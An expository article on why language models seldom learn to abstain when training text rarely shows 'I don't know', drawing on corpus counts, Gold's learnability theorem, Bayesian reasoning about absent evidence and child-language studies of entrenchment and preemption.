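# How language models can learn to abstain when their training text rarely shows abstention

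## What is abstention, and how rare is it in training text?

A language model abstains when it gives no answer to a question, most simply by saying "I don't know", because it does not know the answer or because nobody could answer the question as put. When a model lacks an answer and gives one anyway, it often hallucinates, meaning that it states something plausible but false as if it were established fact. Language models learn from text written by people, who mostly state what they know and seldom write that they cannot answer a question. Children learning their first language face a similar problem, because they must work out what speakers never say while hearing almost only what speakers do say. Whether a model could learn to abstain in a similar way depends partly on what its training text contains, which researchers have measured less than one might expect.

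### How language models learn

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities always sum to one, so the model cannot leave the next slot blank. An abstention has to be a string of tokens like any other, and it has to compete with every other continuation.

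In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text. Its loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the token that occurred lowers the probability of the others. A continuation that never occurs gets no other penalty, because nobody labels it as wrong.

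Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of questions for testing whether models abstain when they should, describes the usual order. Developers first collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them token by token, as before. Then people compare responses, and training shifts the model towards the ones they liked better. More recently, developers have added rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

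Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calibrated model whose predictions with a confidence of 0.45 are right 45 times in 100. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A well-calibrated model does not necessarily abstain. If it gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365 of being a stranger's birthday, it is about as well calibrated as it can be, but it may still name a day unless something makes it put its low confidence into words.

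### What counts as abstaining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, gives the broadest classification. It defines abstention as declining to answer a query, fully or in part, and describes an idealised system that scores whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response are compatible with human values. The system abstains if any score falls below a threshold the designer has chosen.

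The check on human values covers requests for dangerous or private information, and declining those is better called refusal. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison that it could describe in detail. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same distinction, leaving aside refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. Abstentions and refusals can share the same wording, such as "I can't help with that", so anyone who counts phrases in a corpus will mix the two.

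Hedging is harder to separate from abstention. Someone who replies "it might be Lyon" has given an answer, but with less commitment. Wen and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty as partial abstention, which makes sense if the listener takes the hedge at face value. But Ulmer and colleagues' review of the linguistics shows that people also hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. Speakers and listeners have used the word "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. A hedge is therefore weak evidence that the person who used it did not know the answer.

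A request for clarification ("which Springfield?") postpones the answer, and Kirichenko and colleagues count it as a form of abstention. It helps only when the user has the missing information. In their example, a dog owner has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out but can supply.

The dog example also illustrates the most important distinction in this subject, between questions nobody could answer as asked and well-formed questions whose answers some people know but a given model does not. Unanswerable questions leave out a necessary detail, assume something false, ask about a matter of taste, or concern something no one has found out. Of the six kinds of question that Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish, five belong mainly to the unanswerable group. The exception is questions about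 events after the model's training. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists further tests of missing knowledge, including questions about obscure people and things.

The division matters for learning from text. If a writer points out that no one can work out a dose without the patient's weight, that is true for every reader, including the model, so the model can safely imitate it. But the wording of a question about an obscure person's birthday doesn't show whether a particular model has learned the date.

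### How rare is "I don't know"?

Saying that training text rarely shows abstention can mean that the words "I don't know" are rare overall, that they are rare where an answer is expected, or that they are rare where the particular model cannot answer. These three claims are not equally well supported.

The phrase "I don't know" is common in speech, but it usually doesn't mean that the speaker lacks information. According to Linguistics Research Digest's *I don't know* (2013), corpus research has found it to be the most frequent three-word phrase in both British and American spoken English, and Cambridge University Press reports the same for its own corpus. The linguist Lynn Grant, whose study the Digest describes, analysed British and New Zealand speech and found that speakers used the phrase more often to convey a feeling or show how sure they were than to say they lacked the information.

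A model can be trained on many examples of "I don't know" without learning when to say it. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles, where 0.45% of sentences, about one in 220, contained "I don't know". The model's top-ranked reply to "What are you doing?", "How old are you?" and "what is your name?" was "I don't know."

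The best counts of how people respond when an answer is expected come from conversation. In *Characterizing the Response Space of Questions*, Ginzburg, Yusupujiang and colleagues (2019) classified the responses to questions in three English corpora and one Polish corpus, with clarification requests as a separate category.

| Corpus | Questions | Direct answer | "I don't know" | Clarification request |
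|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus (mainly open conversation) | 506 | 61.26% | 4.35% | 8.30% |
| BEE (electronics tutoring) | 256 | 77.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| MapTask (giving directions) | 467 | 79.0% | 0.40% | 3.20% |
| Spokes (casual Polish conversation) | 205 | 51.71% | 10.24% | 3.41% |

The samples are small, with the 4.35% based on about 22 responses and the 0.40% on two, but the spread is still wide. One plausible reason is that people choose whom they ask. Stivers (2010), in *An overview of the question–response system in American English conversation*, examined 328 questions and found that 76% received an answer, 5% received no response, and 19% received a response that was not an answer. Abstentions make up at most that 19%, because it also includes "maybe", "probably" and indirect replies. In conversations among three or more people, 85% of the questions concerned something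 in the addressee's own domain, such as their plans or their work. Abstention is uncommon in conversation partly because speakers direct their questions to someone likely to know the answer, which chatbot users do not do.

In conversation, "I don't know" is a minority response, but not a negligible one. For written text, which makes up most of a pretraining corpus, a search found no comparable count. The nearest is a count of hedges in *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which covers the part of the Pile, an open pretraining corpus, that comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five hedges, including "I think" and "it could be", appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. Expressions of certainty, such as "I know" and "I'm sure", were less common in answers (104) than in questions (280). People who post answers evidently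 do express doubt, but while giving an answer, and often out of politeness. In 25 of the posts read by hand, "I think" politely introduced an instruction or a correction. The expressions counted did not include "I don't know". Other sources may look different, since Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of such markers varies considerably between newspapers, books, scientific papers and Reddit comments.

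The search also found no count that tests the remaining claim, that words of abstention are rare where a particular model lacks the answer. This claim bears most directly on hallucination, because a model needs to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. To test it, a researcher would have to find which questions in a corpus a given model cannot answer and see how the writers replied. The result would apply only to that model. Wen and colleagues list a broader question as still open, namely how examples of abstention are distributed in pretraining corpora and what effect this has.

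### The writer's ignorance and the model's

Even without a count, we can expect text to be a poor guide to abstention for two reasons. The first is that people who don't know an answer often write nothing. In conversation, a question is usually addressed to a particular person, and Stivers found that this person was the one who responded in 94% of such cases. Someone who doesn't know has to say so or be rude. But a question on a web forum is addressed to nobody in particular. A thousand people may read it, and the 990 who have no idea move on without replying, while the few who know, or think they know, write an answer. Encyclopedias and textbooks also leave out whatever their authors could not establish. Text therefore overstates how often people can answer questions.

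The other reason would remain even if all 990 of those readers posted. "I don't know" describes what the writer knew at the time. A model trained on that sentence was also trained on other text, so its knowledge may differ from the writer's.

Ilse Marrow is a fictional retired piano tuner. Someone asks on a local message board when her birthday is, and her nephew writes that it is 9 March. A neighbour, answering the same question elsewhere, writes "No idea, sorry." Both answers are true. Someone then asks a model that was trained on neither post, "When is Ilse Marrow's birthday?"

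The model has read many birthdays, but nothing about Ilse Marrow's. Suppose that in such text 96% of replies give a date and 4% say they don't know, roughly the rate in British conversation. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will put 96% of its probability on dates, spread over the calendar at about 0.26% a day. Out of 100 replies, 96 will name a date, and about one date in 365 will be right. The other four will correctly abstain, but because people in general say they don't know at that rate, not because the model lacks information about Marrow.

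If the model trains on the neighbour's post but not the nephew's, it becomes more likely to answer this question with "No idea". That happens to be the right response, because the model, like the neighbour, lacks the date. If the model trains on both posts, the same sentence is a bad example, because it makes the model less likely to give a date it has seen.

Whether a chatbot abstains also depends on how the program picks its words. "No idea" has a probability of 4% and each date has 0.26%, so a program that searched for the most likely complete reply would abstain. Something like this probably happened with the film-subtitle model, where the probability of giving a name was split among replies such as "My name is Robert" and "My name is John", while the probability of "I don't know" was not split. But that rule would also abstain when asked to name any day in March, where the probability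 is spread out because many answers are right. Chatbots normally build a reply one token at a time, and at the first token the probabilities of all the openings that lead to a date add up.

The gaps in a writer's knowledge and a model's may partly overlap. People presumably say they don't know more often about obscure topics, which a model's training text also covers less. A model might learn that link and abstain more often about piano tuners than about presidents. Adding more statements of ignorance to the training text is less promising, and there is a proof that it does not remove hallucination.

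One experiment comes close to testing whether pretraining supplies the link. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese alone, with no post-training. They gave it 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, and 92 in which a real figure does something fictional, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The average was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had encoded history. Some of the gap may arise simply because an art of flying is an unlikely topic, whatever the model has learned about Su Shi.

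They also counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard" in what the model wrote. If the model had learned to link these phrases to obscurity, they should have been more common on unfamiliar questions. They were less common, at 3.5% against 8.3% on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to the model having learned a courtesy from the old texts, in which a minister protests that "this foolish minister does not know" and then answers at length. The comparison comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and the researchers call it suggestive. They ran similar tests on seven English and Japanese models, the largest with 1.56 billion parameters, and expressions of uncertainty did not track what was unfamiliar in any of them. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the result leaves open whether a much larger one would learn the link from text alone.

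## How can a learner find out what is ruled out when it hears only what is said?

English speakers say both "John gave a book to the library" and "John gave the library a book". They also say "John donated a book to the library" but reject "John donated the library a book". A child who has heard "give", "send" and "show" in both patterns has good reason to expect "donate" to work the same way, and nothing the child hears contradicts that. Yet the child grows up to find "donated the library a book" wrong. Linguists call this puzzle Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979.

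Children sometimes overgeneralise, meaning that they extend a pattern to a case that speakers reject, though Baker at first supposed that they never do. According to *Baker's Paradox IV* (2014), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, children overextend the two patterns about 5% of the time, in sentences such as "I said him no", which is about as often as they make past-tense errors like "goed". These errors come from an ability children need, since without it they could only repeat what others have said. Conwell and Demuth tested this ability with the invented verb "pilk", and found that children as young as three who heard "I pilked the cup to Petey" could go on to say "I pilked Petey the cup". Because children extend verbs beyond the patterns they have heard, the puzzle is to explain how they later stop overgeneralising.

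### Do adults correct them?

A correction gives a child direct negative evidence, a signal that a particular expression is wrong. In a study of parents' conversations with their children published in 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that explicit corrections of grammar were very rare. Children can also misunderstand the corrections they do get. The psychologist David McNeill recorded a mother who kept telling her child to say "nobody likes me" instead of "Nobody don't like me". After several rounds the child said "Nobody don't likes me", adding the "-s" but keeping the double negative.

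Psychologists then looked for subtler signals. Parents might ask "What?", or rephrase the child's words, more often after an ungrammatical sentence than after a grammatical one. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, called this noisy feedback and argued that it is too weak to help. Suppose, using invented figures, that a parent rephrases 20% of a child's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of the grammatical ones. If the child thinks a sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the parent then rephrases it, the child should put the chance that it was wrong at 62.5% (0.20 divided by 0.32). To become reasonably sure, the child would have to say the same sentence many times and tally the replies. Marcus calculated that this would take at least 85 verbatim repetitions.

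He also objected that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, yet all children learn to speak. He added that some of the apparent feedback may come from how researchers sort the replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so when they repeat a child's sentence word for word, that sentence was nearly always grammatical too. The repetition then looks like approval even if the parent didn't intend it that way.

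Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, took a more favourable view. They followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. When a child made an error, adults often checked what the child meant by restating it in the conventional form. They did this significantly more often than they repeated sentences without errors, and at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax. The children seemed to notice, because they repeated the corrected words, said "yeah" or "uh-huh", and objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

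The disagreement is largely about how much a child can learn from a single reply. In Marcus's calculation, a reply is a weak yes-or-no signal about a whole sentence, so the child must average over many of them. For Chouinard and Clark, a reformulation also shows the child where the error is. If a child says "I said him no" and her father asks "You said no to him?", the two sentences have the same meaning but different forms, so the child can infer that his form is the usual one. A child who reasons like this doesn't need 85 repetitions. The children's next turns show that they were paying attention, but not that they stopped making the error permanently. A sample of five children also can't establish whether every child gets such help, and the adults reformulated less often as the children grew older.

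Even an attentive parent can correct only what a child says. Most English speakers have presumably never been corrected for saying "donated the library a book", but they still reject it. A language model in pretraining gets no correction at all, because it produces no sentences for anyone to correct.

Marcus concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors. One such mechanism might use indirect negative evidence, the absence of an expression where one would have expected it. For a long time, a famous theorem seemed to count against this idea.

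### Gold's learning game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical analysis of what a learner can find out from examples alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) presents a simple form of the proof, and a family of toy languages can illustrate it. Language 1 contains only the sentences "It was good" and "It was very good". Language 2 adds "It was very very good", language 3 allows up to three "very"s, and so on. The family also includes an unlimited language, which allows any number of "very"s.

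A teacher secretly picks one language from the family and presents its sentences one at a time. The teacher may use any order and repeat sentences, but every sentence of the language must eventually appear. After each sentence, the learner names a language. It wins if, from some point on, it always names the right one. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point. Gold counted a family as learnable only if a single learner could win for every language in the family and every order of presentation.

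A cautious learner could always guess the smallest language that contains everything it has heard. If the teacher picked language 3, this learner is right as soon as it hears three "very"s in a row. But if the teacher picked the unlimited language, longer sentences keep arriving and the learner never stops raising its guess. A bolder learner might switch to the unlimited language once it has heard six "very"s. If the teacher had picked language 6, no sentence would ever reveal the mistake, because every sentence of language 6 is also a sentence of the unlimited language. Hearing more sentences will eventually expose a guess that is too small, but never one that is too large.

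No cleverer strategy helps, because the teacher can defeat any learner. The teacher presents sentences from language 1 until the learner settles on language 1, then adds the sentences of language 2 until the learner settles on language 2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to settle on the language in use, the teacher stays with that language forever, and the learner never identifies it. If the learner settles every time, it changes its guess infinitely often. The whole sequence then contains exactly the sentences of the unlimited language, but the learner never settles on that language. The same proof works for any family that contains an endless chain of ever larger languages and the language made up of all their sentences.

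The learner can succeed if the teacher also presents strings that are not in the language and labels them as wrong. If the language is number 6, the sentence with seven "very"s will eventually arrive labelled "wrong", which rules out the unlimited language. The learner can work through a list of all the candidates, always naming the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the right one on at least one string, and the label for that string will eventually arrive. Only finitely many candidates come before the right one, so the learner reaches it and stays there.

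Johnson documents how often cognitive scientists have misread the theorem. It concerns families of languages and how their members overlap, but some took it to mean that a language with a complicated grammar is unlearnable. A family with only one member is trivially learnable, however complicated the language, because the learner can always name that language. The proof also covers every possible rule for turning sentences into guesses, so it applies to learners with built-in biases or limited memory, which others thought were exempt.

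What Gold's theorem implies for children depends on whether the possible human languages form a family that the theorem shows can't be learned from positive examples alone, and on whether parents behave like Gold's teacher. Those who believe that much of grammar is innate can argue that human languages don't form such a family, because inborn constraints exclude most of the candidates.

### From absence to ungrammaticality

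Clark and Lappin, in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, argue that Gold's results do not apply to children. Gold's learner has to succeed on every order of presentation, including one from a teacher who withholds sentences on purpose. Suppose a child has heard "I am" and "He is" followed by an adjective thousands of times, but has never heard "He am". It seems reasonable to conclude that "He am tired" is wrong. Gold's learner can't conclude this even after a trillion sentences, because the teacher may be saving "He am tired" for later, so it can infer nothing from frequency. Parents don't withhold sentences on purpose, and if their speech is roughly a random sample of what English speakers say, a child can learn from frequencies.

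As early as 1981, Noam Chomsky, the linguist most closely associated with innate grammar, suggested that a learner could rule out a structure that doesn't appear in simple sentences where one would expect it. Clark and Lappin divide this inference into two steps and ask what would justify each.

The learner first infers from a sentence's absence that it is improbable. If "He am tired" never appears in a large sample, the learner concludes that speakers rarely say it. This step requires a representative sample. Clark and Lappin assume that each sentence is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which they admit is not literally true. A question makes an answer more likely to follow, and a visiting relative temporarily changes what a child hears. But it would be enough to make the weaker assumption that observed frequencies quickly settle near the true ones.

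The learner then infers that a sentence is ungrammatical from its comparatively low probability. No fixed cut-off would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because most grammatical sentences are extremely improbable too. If every grammatical sentence had a probability of at least one in a million, a language could have at most a million of them, since probabilities sum to one, but English has no such limit. A forty-word sentence about a piano tuner's pension may be grammatical although nobody has ever said it, while a short ungrammatical sentence such as "He am tired" may occur occasionally in songs, slips of the tongue, or the speech of other children and non-native speakers.

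The learner has to ask whether a sentence is rarer than it would be if it were grammatical. Clark and Lappin express this with a threshold g(w) that can differ from one sentence w to the next:

w is grammatical exactly when p(w) > g(w),

where p(w) is the probability of the sentence. Underneath this lies the assumption that two different languages never give rise to exactly the same distribution of sentences. If they could, even a learner that knew every probability perfectly would be unable to tell which of the two it was hearing.

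One threshold they propose multiplies how often sentences begin the way w does by how often they end the way w does, then scales the result down by a constant. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one sentence in 50 begins with "He" and one in 2,000 ends with "am tired". If beginnings and endings combined freely, one sentence in 100,000 would be "He am tired". With a constant of 0.1, the threshold is one in a million. If "He am tired" were grammatical, a learner that has heard ten million sentences would be expected to have heard it at least ten times, and the chance of never having heard it would be less than 1 in 20,000.

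The same ten million sentences give a learner no evidence about "He am flabbergasted" taken alone. So few sentences end in "am flabbergasted" that nobody would expect to hear it after "He" even if it were grammatical. To reject it, the learner has to pool all sentences of the form "He am" plus an adjective, which together would be frequent if they were grammatical. Clark and Lappin stress that this evidence is limited to sentences that would be frequent if they were grammatical.

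Clark and Lappin argue for the threshold indirectly. Children hear some ungrammatical sentences and learn their language anyway, so something in the distribution must separate the grammatical sentences from the rest. This argument doesn't show that a child could work out where the threshold lies, and Clark and Lappin do not present their analysis as a model of how children learn.

Random sampling is not enough by itself. Suppose the learner may assume only that every grammatical sentence has a probability above zero and every other string has a probability of zero. After n sentences without "He am tired", it can infer that that string's probability is probably below about 1/n, but not that it is zero. An adversary who chooses the probabilities can make any grammatical sentence as rare as they like, which is as bad for the learner as an adversary who chooses the order of the sentences.

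*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) applies the same weak assumption to language models. It treats the correct statements as the language to be learned and every other string as a hallucination. The model learns from random examples, and every correct statement has some positive probability of appearing, however small. The paper proves that for most families of candidate languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot in the limit produce all the unseen correct statements and no incorrect ones. Some algorithm can do this for any family that can be listed if it also receives incorrect examples labelled as such. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved that, without those labels, an algorithm can still learn to avoid incorrect statements if it may leave some correct ones unsaid. The impossibility result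 does not rule out learning from absence when the learner knows more about the distribution, in particular how often a thing would appear if it were permitted.

### How much does an absence show?

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose a learner wants to know whether "donate" permits the pattern in "donated the library a book", and begins with an even prior, meaning that it thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Let r be the share of the verb's occurrences that the pattern would make up if it were permitted. If the occurrences are independent, the chance of hearing none in n occurrences is (1 − r)ⁿ. If the pattern is forbidden, and speakers never slip, that chance is 1. The probability that the pattern is permitted, given that it has not appeared, is therefore

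(1 − r)ⁿ / ((1 − r)ⁿ + 1).

If r = 5% and n = 20, the chance of never hearing a permitted pattern is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The probability that the pattern is permitted is then 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%, so the learner should lean slightly towards thinking it forbidden. After 500 occurrences, the chance of hearing none is less than one in a hundred billion, and the learner can be almost certain that the pattern is forbidden. But if the pattern would make up only 0.1% of occurrences, the probability that it is permitted is still about 38% after 500 occurrences without it.

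| Expected share if permitted | Still possibly permitted after none in 20 | After none in 500 | After none in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 38% | 0.7% |

The strength of the evidence depends roughly on r times n, the number of times the learner should have heard the pattern by now if it were permitted. Once that number reaches three and the pattern still has not appeared, the probability that it is permitted has dropped to about 5%. A learner can hear a verb 500 times and still have almost no evidence about a use that is rare even for verbs that allow it.

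The calculation also suggests why children might make errors first and stop later. A child who has found that most verbs of giving take both patterns should not start from an even prior. Suppose the child begins 90% sure that "donate" takes both. With r at 5%, the probability is still 76% after 20 occurrences, so "donated the library a book" is a reasonable guess. After 100 occurrences the probability falls to 5%, without anyone correcting the child.

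Other verbs are the obvious source for both the prior and the expected share. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010) built a Bayesian model that learns about individual verbs and about verbs in general at the same time. They report that it goes through the same broad stages as children, and they propose such models as a way to resolve Baker's paradox. It is less clear which occurrences a child should count. On the entrenchment hypothesis, every use of "donate" is evidence against the missing pattern, while on the preemption hypothesis, only uses of a rival form with the same meaning are.

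Real speech also contains mistakes, so a single appearance doesn't prove that a pattern is permitted. Suppose speakers use a forbidden pattern by accident in 0.1% of a verb's occurrences, and would use it in 5% if it were permitted. A learner that hears the pattern once in 500 occurrences of the verb should conclude that it is forbidden, because a permitted pattern would have turned up about 25 times. Clark and Lappin similarly point out that one observation shows only that a sentence's probability is above zero.

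### Which learners can use absence?

The calculation works only for a learner that treats what it hears as a sample of what people say. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compares this kind of learner, called generative, with a discriminative one. A generative learner estimates how probable each sentence is, assuming that the sentences it receives come from the distribution it is estimating. A discriminative learner learns to sort sentences into right and wrong, and assumes nothing about why it received these sentences and not others.

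They invented a language with four verbs and three word orders, and chose how often each combination would appear, marked as right or wrong.

| Verb | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb 1 | 9 right | 9 right | 6 wrong |
| Verb 2 | 3 wrong | 18 right | 3 wrong |
| Verb 3 | 18 right | 3 wrong | 3 wrong |
| Verb 4 | 18 right | none | 6 wrong |

The test was whether a learner would accept verb 4 in order 2, a combination that never appeared with either label. For the generative learner, Hsu and Griffiths trained a Bayesian model on the correct sentences alone. The model estimated that verb 4 occurs in order 1 essentially all the time, so they classed its use in order 2 as ungrammatical. For the discriminative learner, they used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a sentence a weight for or against the sentence being correct. The combination of verb 4 and order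 2 got no weight because no example contained it. But order 2 had been correct 27 times and incorrect 3 times, and verb 4 had been correct 18 times and incorrect 6 times. Both features counted in favour, so the model accepted the sentence.

The researchers then taught the language to 22 people, using cartoon scenes with spoken and written descriptions. Everyone received the same 96 sentences and the same information about which were grammatical. In the generative condition, an adult character spoke all the correct sentences and a child character all the wrong ones. In the discriminative condition, people judged each sentence and then learned whether they were right. People in the generative condition overwhelmingly rejected verb 4 in order 2, while most in the discriminative condition accepted it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), although the sample was small.

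Learning from absence also led people in the generative condition to reject correct sentences. They accepted verb 1 in its two correct orders only 68% and 72% of the time, even though they had heard each order nine times. People in the discriminative condition accepted both every time. Many in the generative group had assumed that a verb could have only one order, so they ruled out an order that the adult speaker had used.

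Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, found the same contrast in a larger language in which more verbs took two orders, and again in one where the rule concerned contractions. In the original design, people in the generative condition also heard sentences they knew to be wrong, which may have made them stricter in general. When the researchers left those sentences out in a further experiment, the difference went in the same direction but was only marginally statistically significant. The experiments show that adults learning tiny languages in a laboratory can use absence in this way, but they don't show that children's grammar depends on it.

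The discriminative group in the first experiment also showed that people can know how often something occurs without drawing a conclusion from it. When this group described scenes themselves, they put verb 4 in order 2 only 20% of the time, which was not significantly different from the generative group's rate. They had learned that this order was unusual for the verb, but they did not treat it as wrong.

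By this classification, a language model in pretraining is a generative learner, because it fits its probabilities to the text it receives. Training gives lower probability to expressions that never occur, which completes the first of Clark and Lappin's two steps. For the second, the learner must compare how probable an expression is with how probable it would be if it were permitted, and the pretraining loss does not require that comparison.

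## Do people avoid unheard forms because a word is frequent or because a rival form is?

English speakers say "The ball rolled" and "Mom rolled the ball". They also say "The baby laughed", but they reject "Mom laughed the baby" and say "Mom made the baby laugh" instead. A child who never hears "Mom laughed the baby" can take its absence as evidence that it is wrong only if she has heard enough sentences in which it could have appeared. Psychologists disagree about which sentences those are.

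According to the entrenchment hypothesis, a child learns to avoid "Mom laughed the baby" by hearing "laugh" in any other sentence, such as "The baby laughed", "Don't laugh" or "Mom made the baby laugh". The more often she hears the verb without hearing "Mom laughed the baby", the surer she becomes that people don't say it. According to the preemption hypothesis, she learns this only from a rival form with the same meaning. When her father says "Mom made the baby laugh", he passes up an opportunity to say "Mom laughed the baby". "The baby laughed" doesn't count, because he may not be thinking about what caused the laughter.

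If entrenchment is right, an error should sound worse the more common its verb is overall, so "Mom laughed the baby" should sound worse than "Mom giggled the baby". If preemption is right, how bad the error sounds should depend instead on how often people use the verb after "made", as in "Mom made the baby laugh". The two explanations are hard to separate because common verbs tend to be common in both respects. Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues (2015), in *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, also point out that every sentence that counts towards preemption counts towards entrenchment. In two earlier studies that tried to separate them, the two measures correlated at 0.7 and 0.9.

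Preempting sentences are rare, but a few may be enough. In the speech to children that Ambridge and colleagues cite, the pattern with "made" accounts for only 0.4% of uses. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* (Ambridge, Maitreyee and colleagues, 2020) reports 649 uses of "giggle" that don't express causation, seven of the type "made the baby giggle", and none of the type "giggled the baby". If "giggle" allowed both ways of expressing causation and speakers used them equally often, the chance of seven "made" sentences in a row would be less than 1%. On the preemption hypothesis, only those seven sentences, and not the other 649, are evidence against "giggled the baby".

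Learners may also use a verb's meaning to work out what to avoid. The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that children sort verbs into classes by meaning and learn which patterns suit each class. "Laugh" and "giggle" belong to a class of partly voluntary expressions of emotion, which take "made", as in "made her laugh". Laughter has a cause inside the person who laughs, so anyone else can bring it about only indirectly, whereas a person can break a vase directly. Meaning could explain how people judge a verb they have never heard before, which neither kind of counting can.

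### Ratings of real verbs

Ambridge and colleagues' 2015 experiment tested 72 five- to six-year-olds, 72 nine- to ten-year-olds and 72 young adults. A talking toy dog described cartoons, sometimes ungrammatically, and the children rated its sentences on a row of five faces from sad to happy. There were several types of error, including "Bart laughed the girl" and "Bart carried Lisa the box". The researchers estimated how common each verb was from 200 million words of British television subtitles.

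The frequency of the rival form made no detectable difference at any age. For each unit increase in the log of the verb's overall frequency, ratings of the errors fell by 0.13 points among the nine- and ten-year-olds and by 0.16 among the adults. The youngest children showed no such effect.

This apparent support for entrenchment comes from a comparison that measured preemption crudely. It counted how often a verb occurs in the rival pattern without adjusting for how common that pattern is in general. A learner would infer very little from seven uses of a verb in an ordinary active sentence, but seven uses of "made the baby giggle" are striking because "made" is so rare with other verbs.

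Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, therefore reanalyzed earlier studies with a better measure, based on the chi-square statistic, of how far a verb's split between two patterns departs from the split for other verbs. Preemption and entrenchment now each predicted ratings in almost every case when tested alone, but their effects could rarely be separated when the two were tested together.

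Errors with the prefix "un-", such as "unsqueeze", are more useful because the frequencies behind the two explanations can vary independently. Entrenchment depends on how often people hear "squeeze", and preemption depends on how often they hear a rival form such as "release". Ambridge and colleagues found separate effects of entrenchment and preemption in these cases. Their meta-analysis across the studies also found both effects reliable, and preemption seemed to grow stronger with age.

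The 2020 study extended the test to English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche', a Mayan language. Each has two ways of expressing causation, and verbs that resist one or the other. In Japanese, for example, many verbs take a causative suffix, while others have a causative stem. In each language, 48 children aged five to six, 48 aged nine to ten and 48 adults rated sentences built from the same 60 verbs. To reduce the overlap, the researchers left the rival forms out of the entrenchment count.

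The ratings show that frequency matters, but not whether it is the frequency of the verb (entrenchment) or of the rival form (preemption). Leaving aside K'iche', for which they had too little text to count verbs reliably, Ambridge and colleagues found a significant effect in 70 of 72 analyses that tested one hypothesis alone. When they put both into the same analysis, only 23 of the 72 effects remained significant, 13 for preemption and 10 for entrenchment, and never both together. A regression can separate two predictors only where they explain different things, and these two explained much the same differences between verbs. The counts were also rough estimates, taken from subtitles and blogs rather than from what the participants had heard.

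Meaning also mattered. Twenty other adults per language watched animations and rated how far an action and its result, such as someone breaking a truck and the truck being broken, merged into a single event. Outside K'iche', these ratings predicted which sentences people accepted in 33 of 36 analyses, and in 25 of 36 once the frequency measures were included. The ratings also carried over between languages. Japanese speakers' ratings correlated with English speakers' preferences at 0.85, compared with 0.82 for English speakers' own ratings.

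Even so, children may not be using meaning to learn the restrictions. *Children learn ergative case marking in Hindi using statistical preemption* examines when Hindi speakers mark the subject of a sentence with "ne". It raises the possibility that verb meanings shaped the language over its history, leaving a pattern that today's children can learn from what they hear.

### Taking frequency and rivalry apart

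If real verbs rarely separate the two hypotheses, researchers can look for exceptions. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, compared new uses of common and less common verbs. People judged it better to "vanish" a rabbit than to "disappear" one. "Disappear" is the more common verb, so entrenchment could explain this, but so could the established rival "make a rabbit disappear". However, people found it just as good to say that a lifeguard "swam" children to shore as that he "backstroked" them there, even though "swim" is far more common. English has no settled rival wording for this. Frequency apparently counted against a new use only when there was an established way to say the same thing.

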